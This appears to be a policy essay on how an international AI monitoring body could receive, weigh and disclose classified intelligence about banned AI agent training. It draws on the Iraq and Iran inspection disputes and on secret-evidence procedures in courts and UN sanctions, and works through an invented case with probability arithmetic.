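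Private companies, including cloud providers, chip makers and AI developers, hold most of the relevant invoices, logs and staff records. Iraq and Iran ran their own weapons programmes, but a government may not know what a company on its territory is training. Baker and colleagues suggest that a government's failure to report a violation it could reasonably have detected may indicate that it was complicit. A company may also have a commercial reason to accuse a rival.

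The inspected party would also have good reason to fear inspectors. Anyone who copied an AI model would have the model itself, which may have been very expensive to train, whereas someone who photographed a calutron would still have to build one. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which led the study by Harack and colleagues, notes that a scheme suitable for road traffic data may be impractical for state secrets or the Coca-Cola formula.

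AI also makes convincing forgeries easier to produce. A forger could use a language model to catch the kind of mistake that exposed the Niger papers, and to write years of consistent emails and meeting notes. Volume, which counted in favour of the Iranian documents, is therefore no longer good evidence that a collection is genuine. A forger could even produce realistic training logs by training a small model and changing the labels. An accused state could also more plausibly dismiss a genuine leak as AI-generated.

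Baker and colleagues point out that forging financial documents is harder when insiders can report it. Inspectors could also compare a leaked file with records the provider does not control, such as an electricity company's bills or a chip maker's deliveries. These checks work better for claims about a data centre than for claims that its owner was building agents.

### Providers that compete with the states they accuse

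The main providers of intelligence on Iraq and Iran did not face the same inspections. The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows the United States and Britain to have nuclear weapons, and Israel never joined it. These countries' companies were also not competing with Iraq to sell uranium enrichment equipment. The United States and China, by contrast, host most of the leading AI developers, so they would probably be both the best-informed providers of intelligence on AI and the states that most needed inspecting.

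A provider in this position can benefit from an accusation even if it proves wrong. If an American tip led to a two-month shutdown of a Chinese data centre, American companies would gain two months on a competitor whether or not inspectors found anything. An ambiguous satellite picture might be enough to cause this, so the tip would not have to be forged. The inspection could also reveal how the Chinese company builds its product, and the company could object to this as Iraq did when it complained that inspectors had learned who guarded its president.

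A provider might also gain by staying silent. Suppose Chinese intelligence discovers that an American company is secretly training banned agents. Reporting this could expose the source, and China might prefer to copy the work or start a programme of its own. Carnegie and Carson argue that the United States kept silent about some nuclear programmes because it feared that others would follow. That fear may be even stronger with AI, since a government that believes agents will bring a large advantage has a strong reason to match a rival that is building them.

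This weakens the suggestion that other countries could trust the United States and China to catch each other. The arrangement works when each government benefits from exposing the other's violations. If both were cheating and each knew the other was, both might stay silent for fear of being accused in return. A third country could mistake their silence for evidence that both were complying.

The body would also have trouble finding neutral experts. UNSCOM had to borrow bomb designers from states with nuclear weapons, and an AI monitoring body would need people who had built advanced models, many of whom work for the companies it would inspect. Under the draft agreement, the United States and China would interview researchers and supply the auditors placed in high-risk organisations.

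Rivalry between providers can make their intelligence more reliable. Much of the intelligence on Iraq and Iran came from the United States and its friends, who shared sources and sometimes repeated one another's mistakes. American and Chinese agencies are much less likely to do either. If both independently told an inspectorate that a third country was hiding a data centre, that would be stronger evidence than the same report from the United States and Israel. Each would also have reason to avoid careless accusations if the other could demand an inspection in return.

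That restraint depends on inspections being possible in both countries, but the draft agreement's veto lets each of them block inspections on its own territory. A tip from one about the other could therefore be discussed, but inspectors could not check it on the ground without the accused state's consent. The two governments might refuse to join without a veto, but the veto would make the inspectorate weakest in the two countries where a hidden programme would probably be most advanced.

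Countries other than the United States and China also hold some evidence. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced ones. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it admits IAEA inspectors under an arrangement with the agency and the United States, and Scher and colleagues suggest something similar for AI. Taiwanese manufacturers' records could help an inspectorate check a claim about a secret stock of chips without relying on American or Chinese intelligence, but not a claim about what the chips were used to train.

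## A procedure for handling classified information in an AI monitoring body

An AI monitoring body would need rules on secret information before it received its first tip, because states would suspect that any rule written during a dispute favoured one side. It could draw many of these rules from the disputes over Iraq and Iran, and others from courts and sanctions bodies, which already decide cases on evidence the accused cannot see.

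The names, events and figures in the following case are invented to show how the rules might work together. Larkfield, a developer, has a licence to train AI tools that do limited tasks on request. A state called Veldia secretly tells the monitoring body that Larkfield is also training an autonomous agent, which the treaty bans. Veldia's companies compete with Larkfield.

### Mandate, intake and records

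The treaty should first define what the body may investigate and how it may use what it learns. The Security Council gave UNSCOM a loosely worded mandate that let inspectors go anywhere at any time but also required them to respect Iraq's sovereignty, and Iraq challenged visits to places it called sensitive. UNMOVIC recommends making the mandate as specific as possible and having states adjust it as circumstances change. To judge Larkfield, inspectors would need a test they could apply, such as whether a developer has trained a model to work for more than a day without human approval. The treaty should also forbid using the body's information for military targeting or commercial gain.

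The best argument against a specific test is that developers will stop just short of it, as Iraq did when it declared a missile range one kilometre under the limit. A technical committee could revise the test every year, but each revision would reopen the dispute over what the treaty bans.

One office should receive all intelligence, as at UNMOVIC, and the body should hire and pay that office's staff itself. This would avoid UNSCOM's dependence on private briefings and borrowed staff. But a single spy in the office could do great damage. The body could limit each officer to a few files, but fewer people would then notice when two tips had the same source. The body might struggle to match what AI companies pay. If it had to borrow experts as a result, it could ask them to interpret a training log without telling them about the tip.

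The office should record who sent each tip, how the provider says it obtained the information, and who may see it. This record might have revealed that France and the United States were relying on the same forged papers about Niger. Instead of naming its informant, Veldia could give each source a permanent code number, so that the office would recognise a second report from the same person. Code numbers would not reveal that two governments were relying on the same forger, so the office would also have to ask each provider whether its information came from another state. The main objection is that a provider may not know the answer, or may prefer to send nothing.

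It would help an AI monitoring body to agree with governments in advance on limits to its use of their classified information. The UN Ombudsperson, who reviews requests for removal from the sanctions list for Islamic State and Al-Qaida, had 22 agreements or arrangements with governments for access to classified information by September 2024 (Office of the Ombudsperson, 2024). These can settle how a report may use the information, which is hard to negotiate under the deadlines of a real case.

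The strictest category could be information for background only. The *Compendium* of a high-level review of UN sanctions proposed letting expert groups read internal UN reporting on this basis, citing it publicly only if the originators agreed. An AI monitoring body could use background information to decide what to ask Larkfield, but should not count it towards a finding.

### Whether to name the provider

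Veldia wants to stay anonymous. Larkfield's home state wants to know who made the accusation, since it could then point out that Veldia's companies would benefit if Larkfield's work were interrupted. Requiring states to make accusations openly would also discourage careless tips, and the test-ban treaty already requires this of states that request an inspection. Naming the accusers would let readers count how many claims came from a single government, which they could not do with the IAEA's 2011 annex on Iran.

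But naming the provider can expose its source. If Larkfield knew that the tip came from Veldia, it could look for employees with family or business connections there. A small country that buys its chips or computing from Larkfield's home state might fear retaliation and stay silent. Naming can also shift the argument from the evidence to the provider's motives, as happened when Iran dismissed the IAEA's findings as Israeli.

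A reasonable compromise would keep the provider's name secret when a tip leads only to a question or an ordinary visit, but require the provider to identify itself if it wants a special inspection. The body could still tell Larkfield's home state that the accusation came from one provider, whose companies compete with Larkfield. Secrecy would offer less protection than it seems to, because so few states could find a secret project inside a leading AI company that Larkfield might guess correctly. It would mostly help small countries with an unexpected piece of information, and the body should particularly want to hear from them.

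### What the tip is worth

Veldia supplies a list of training tasks, supposedly copied from Larkfield's files. The office has to authenticate it by checking its origin, then looking for internal contradictions, then comparing it with outside records, which is roughly the order that would have exposed the Niger papers. These checks guard against crude forgeries, but AI makes good ones easy to produce, and Veldia may have removed details that staff need. A list that passes may therefore still be forged. Checking also takes time, and Larkfield could finish its training before it is done, so staff should start collecting other evidence at once.

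Analysts then need to estimate how likely the accusation is to be true. Suppose that 2 per cent of licensed developers are secretly training agents, and that the body would receive a tip like Veldia's about 60 per cent of the guilty developers and 5 per cent of the innocent ones. Out of 1,000 developers, 20 would be guilty and 980 innocent. The body would receive tips about 12 of the guilty developers and 49 of the innocent ones, so only 12 of the 61 tips, or about 20 per cent, would be right. Veldia's tip therefore raises the probability of guilt from 2 per cent to about 20 per cent, but the accusation is still probably false.

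The body next looks for corroboration that Veldia does not control. It obtains records from Larkfield's electricity supplier, which show that the company's data centre ran at full power for five weeks longer than its declared work required. Suppose such records are four times as likely if the accusation is true. Analysts can combine the evidence by multiplying the odds:

(2 ÷ 98) × (60 ÷ 5) × 4 = 48 ÷ 49

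Odds of 48 to 49 are a probability of about 49 per cent.

Veldia then sends a second tip repeating the accusation, and the tip's code number shows that it comes from the same informant. The informant would probably repeat the story whether or not it was true, so the second tip adds no evidence. If the office had not recorded the source, analysts might have multiplied the odds by 12 again and become almost certain that the accusation was true.

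| Evidence | Odds multiplied by | Odds that the accusation is true | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | | 1 to 49 | 2% |
| Veldia's first tip | 12 | 12 to 49 | 20% |
| Power records | 4 | 48 to 49 | 49% |
| Second tip from the same source | 1 | 48 to 49 | 49% |
| The second tip, wrongly treated as independent | 12 | 576 to 49 | 92% |

The power records count as separate evidence only if Veldia's informant did not base the story on the same surge in power use. They also do not show whether Larkfield was training an agent or a permitted tool. The surge may have come from Larkfield repeating a failed training run or renting its spare chips to a customer. *Playing Fair With Sanctions*, which sets out fair procedures for UN sanctions inquiries, recommends that experts consider information that favours the accused both before and during an investigation. For Larkfield, that would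 mean asking the electricity supplier whether the data centre had similar surges before the supposed project began.

The strongest objection to this arithmetic is that the figures are guesses. The same evidence would make the accusation 84 per cent likely to be true if 10 per cent of developers were cheating, but only 19 per cent likely if half of one per cent were. Veldia's rivalry with Larkfield could also make its tips less reliable. If Veldia's agencies sent such tips about 20 per cent of innocent developers, instead of 5 per cent, the tip and the power records together would bring the probability to only 20 per cent. But analysts who judge by instinct also make these assumptions, usually without writing them down. Writing down the figures at least lets two analysts who disagree find out why.

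### Question, visit or special inspection

At 49 per cent, the accusation is slightly more likely to be false than true. That is too weak to justify declaring a violation but strong enough to justify a visit, because a mistaken declaration would do much more harm than a needless visit. Suppose governments think that missing a secret agent would be 20 times as harmful as making a needless visit. A visit that had a 70 per cent chance of finding such a project would then be justified once the probability that the accusation was true passed about 7 per cent. Suppose they also think that condemning an innocent developer would be 19 times as harmful as failing to condemn a guilty one. The body should then declare a violation only if that probability is at least 95 per cent. Governments would have to choose these ratios, since they depend on how much harm people are willing to risk.

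The body would have three ways to proceed. It could ask Larkfield to explain the extra five weeks. It could make an ordinary visit, which every licensed developer would have to accept at short notice. Or it could ask its governing council for a special inspection of an undeclared site, or of one that the home state had closed. The ordinary visit, a middle option that the IAEA lacked in North Korea in 1993, would let the body investigate Larkfield without accusing anyone.

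The best argument against moving step by step is that each step warns the party being inspected. Iran rebuilt much of the site at Parchin after the IAEA asked to see it, and Larkfield could move a model and delete its records in a day. The body should therefore collect whatever it can from electricity suppliers, chip makers and cloud companies before it asks Larkfield anything, and go straight to a visit if the remaining evidence could easily disappear.

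Larkfield could also infer from an unexpected visit that it had an informant. To prevent this, the body could choose most of its visits at random. If nine in ten were random, Larkfield could infer little from the arrival of inspectors. The random visits would be expensive, however, and inspectors who knew about the tip might still reveal it by going straight to one room.

Suppose a visit would find evidence of an agent at 70 per cent of guilty developers and apparent evidence at 2 per cent of innocent ones. If the inspectors found such evidence at Larkfield, the probability of guilt would rise to about 97 per cent. If they found nothing, it would fall to about 23 per cent, slightly higher than after Veldia's first tip. A clean visit would not clear Larkfield by itself, but an invoice from a customer who had rented the chips for those five weeks might, if the customer's own records matched.

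The treaty should specify how much evidence is enough to close a case, because an AI monitoring body that waited for certainty would never close one. UNMOVIC warned that making a state prove a negative leads to "unending inspections". The panel under Amorim accepted that some uncertainty was inevitable in Iraq and considered how much to tolerate a policy judgement.

### Evidence that the accused cannot see

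Larkfield and its home state should both have a right to reply, since a company may know things that its government does not. Inspectors should secure the records first, so that Larkfield cannot adjust them to match the accusation. Iran could reasonably complain that it had to answer documents without being allowed copies. But Veldia says its informant was one of only five people with access to the list of training tasks, so showing Larkfield the list could expose the informant.

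The body could refuse any information that the accused could never be allowed to see. This rule would be fair and easy to understand, and it would protect Larkfield from a forgery that it had no chance to expose. But it would exclude much of what informants inside companies could report, and they are among the few people who know what a model is for.

British courts accept secret evidence in some civil cases through a closed material procedure. The government shows the evidence to the judge and to a special advocate, a security-cleared lawyer who represents the excluded party's interests. According to the UK Government's *Closed Material Procedure* (2024), this allows courts to hear claims against the state that they might otherwise be unable to hear. Duncan Ouseley, a retired judge, reviewed the procedure and found that it was meeting its objectives, but made 20 recommendations for improving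 it.

Advocates can challenge both the evidence and the need to keep it secret. But once they have seen the evidence, they need permission to consult the person they represent. Suppose Veldia's informant described a meeting at Larkfield's headquarters on 3 March. An advocate might be unable to ask Larkfield whether the building was open that day, because the question would reveal the date. Since 2016 an informal agreement has let advocates ask the government's lawyers directly for permission, which they can give without going to court. This saves time but shows those lawyers what the advocate is thinking.

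The system also depends on trust. In *Al-Libi v Home Office & others*, the High Court judge Chamberlain (2026) describes how some terrorism suspects in the early 2000s refused to deal with their advocates. The law officers who appointed the advocates also advised the ministers who had detained the suspects. After a parliamentary inquiry, the government agreed to let excluded parties nominate their own advocates. In 2006 it set up an office to support the advocates inside its own legal department, with rules to keep the two separate.

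In April 2024, according to the UK Human Rights Blog's *Secret Justice* (2024), 25 special advocates refused new appointments until the government fixed defects in the system, including a lack of support. They made up most of the special advocates practising in England, Wales and Northern Ireland.

The separation failed in January 2026. Rachel Toney was the special advocate for a Guantanamo prisoner suing the British government for alleged complicity in torture. She was using secret papers from an earlier, similar case to argue for wider disclosure. Government staff, including a member of the legal team opposing her client, opened her safe while she was away. They took files and notes and deleted a folder from her secure computer. Lawyers at the intelligence agencies had discussed reporting her to her regulator.

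Chamberlain found that the staff had not acted unlawfully and that no lawyer acting for the government in the case had read the papers, which the staff had sealed in tamper-proof bags. But he called the opposing team's involvement "glaringly inappropriate". The government apologised and returned the papers. Chamberlain also ruled that advocates need permission before using secret documents from one case in another. An AI monitoring body should give that permission readily, because an advocate who has seen several files may recognise the same informant behind apparently separate tips.

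The UN's Ombudsperson instead gathers information from governments, interviews the person who wants to come off the sanctions list, and makes a recommendation. Since June 2024 the person has received the full report with sensitive passages removed, instead of a summary. By September 2024, 102 cases had reached a decision, and 71 of the requests had succeeded. The Ombudsperson asks only whether there is enough reason to keep someone on the list now, so a successful request does not mean the original listing was wrong. Still, people evidently benefit a good deal from having someone independent examine their reply.

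The method works only if governments cooperate. In the two cases completed in the previous six months, seven states did not answer the Ombudsperson's requests. The office still depended on the UN Secretariat for administration and said it lacked full autonomy.

Courts in the European Union are stricter when they review sanctions. The authority must give the accused at least a summary of its reasons and show that they are well founded. If the authority will not show the judges its evidence, they decide on the disclosed material alone. If it shows them evidence that really must stay secret from the accused, they consider how far the accused's inability to answer that evidence makes it less convincing. But a single well-supported reason can be enough to keep the sanctions in place.

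An AI monitoring body could combine these methods by accepting secret information as grounds for a question or a visit, but declaring a violation only if Larkfield had been able to answer the decisive evidence. The body would also give Larkfield a summary specific enough to answer, rather than just citing "concerns about compliance". The summary could say that, since January, Larkfield had trained a model at a particular data centre to work for several days without human approval. Larkfield could answer that with its training records, and the summary would not point to the informant.

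An advocate could test any evidence that remained secret. Larkfield should choose the advocate from a standing list, and the advocate's support staff and budget should be outside the monitoring body. The hardest problem would be security clearance, because Veldia would not want a citizen of Larkfield's home state to read its intelligence. The advocate would probably have to come from a third country that both governments trusted, and in a dispute between the United States and China there might be very few candidates.

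Under these rules, some guilty developers would escape a formal finding because the only proof against them was too secret to use. That is a serious drawback when the violation may be dangerous. But the body could keep visiting those developers, and a rival would find it harder to get an innocent company condemned on evidence that nobody could challenge.

### Reporting no more than the evidence supports

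The body should grade each claim separately instead of giving one verdict on a whole file, as the IAEA did with Iran in 2011. A report on Larkfield could state that inspectors had confirmed the extra power use, that one provider had alleged that an agent was trained there, and that the purpose of the computing was unresolved. The grades might run from "unresolved" through "probable violation" to "established violation", each with a published definition. Larkfield's case would be graded "unresolved" before the visit.

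Governments and newspapers may ignore the grades and quote the most alarming sentence, as they did with the IAEA's leaked paper on Iran in 2009. Even the word "unresolved" could drive away Larkfield's customers and so reward Veldia for a false tip. The body should therefore keep unresolved cases confidential until it has visited the developer and heard the developer's reply. It could publish the number of unresolved cases without naming the companies.

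### Whether to tell Veldia what inspectors found

After the visit, Veldia asks whether its tip was right. Under a strict one-way rule, like the one the Amorim panel proposed, the body would not answer. The rule would be simple to enforce, because any message about findings would break it. It would also prevent Veldia from using tips to learn about Larkfield's business. If Veldia sent tips about ten buildings and got a yes or no on each, it could find out which ones held large numbers of chips.

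The argument against a strict rule is that a provider cannot correct a bad source if it never learns that the source was wrong. The Institute for Science and International Security adds that some investigations require a two-way exchange of information. When inspectors in Iraq found equipment with both civilian and military uses, they routinely asked the supplier country about it. Inspectors at Larkfield might similarly need a chip maker to tell them who had bought certain chips. If the chip maker were in Veldia, asking about the serial numbers would reveal part of what the inspectors had found. The inspectors could hide those numbers in a much longer list, but a strict rule would forbid even that.

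The UN's sanctions system now gives states more feedback on the information they provide. Since June 2024, the Office of the Ombudsperson has sent its full report to the states that provided substantive information as soon as it goes to the sanctions committee. These states can then see how the Ombudsperson used their information, though he does not tell them which way he is leaning before the report is sent. But his reports do not contain industrial secrets that companies in those states would like to have.

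Delayed feedback on accuracy would probably be the best compromise. Once a year, the body could tell Veldia how many of an informant's tips its inspections had supported, had not supported, or could not test. It would give no places or dates and wait until it had at least five results for that informant. Veldia could then stop relying on a consistently bad source without learning what was in a particular building.

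A yearly summary would come too late in a crisis. In early 2003, it would not have helped governments reconsider their sources on Iraq before the invasion. The governing council could allow a faster answer in an emergency, provided Larkfield's home state received the same answer. The body should also use the results itself, even when it tells Veldia nothing. If many of Veldia's tips proved wrong, analysts should give the next one less weight.

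### Outside audit

Larkfield would have little reason to trust that these rules were being followed if only the body's own staff checked. Auditors from several states, including rivals, should examine who opened each file, what messages left the building and what equipment inspectors installed. They would need technicians who could take equipment apart to find anything like the antennas in UNSCOM's camera relays. The auditors should also hear complaints from developers. The panel under Amorim suggested that a reformed commission might consider Iraq's complaints about inspectors' behavior.

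Auditors could publish figures on the use of secret information without revealing the evidence itself. The Ministry of Justice's *Report on the use of closed material procedure* (2026) does this for British courts. In the year to 24 June 2025, ministers made 12 of the 13 new applications to use the procedure. Courts approved 16 applications, some from earlier years, and revoked no approvals. They also issued five secret and six public final judgments on the substance of cases. Similar figures for an AI monitoring body would show who was using secret information and how often it led to a finding.

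The best argument against an audit is that it gives more people access to the secrets. Annual figures can also miss serious failures. They would not have revealed the search of Toney's safe, which became known because she complained and a judge published what had happened. Auditors would need to be as free as the judge was to publish faults, even if this embarrassed the body or a powerful provider.

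### Signs that the procedure is failing

Outsiders could use these figures to spot problems. If all the tips came from one group of allies and all the accusations concerned its rivals, the body would be serving that group's interests even if every tip were accurate. A sudden increase in tips just before a rival company released a new model would also be suspicious, as would a fall in tips from small countries after one of them had been exposed as a provider.

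The share of visits that find violations should roughly match the strength of the evidence that led to them. With evidence as strong as that against Larkfield, about seven visits in 20 should find signs of an agent. If none did, the tips would be worse than analysts thought or the inspectors would be missing violations. If all 20 did, the inspectors might be seeing violations where there were none. It would be particularly bad if visits never cleared anyone, because an innocent developer would then gain nothing by cooperating.

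Other signs would appear in the documents. Summaries might become so vague that developers could answer only with a general denial. The body might describe a case in more severe terms from one year to the next without citing new evidence, or leave cases open for years after it last asked a question about them. Auditors might report year after year that they had found nothing wrong.

Some of the clearest warnings would be people refusing to take part. Advocates might refuse appointments, as they did in Britain in 2024, or developers might stop using their right to reply. If Veldia's companies began copying methods that Larkfield had shown only to inspectors, the ban on passing findings back would probably have failed, even if the auditors had reported no breach.
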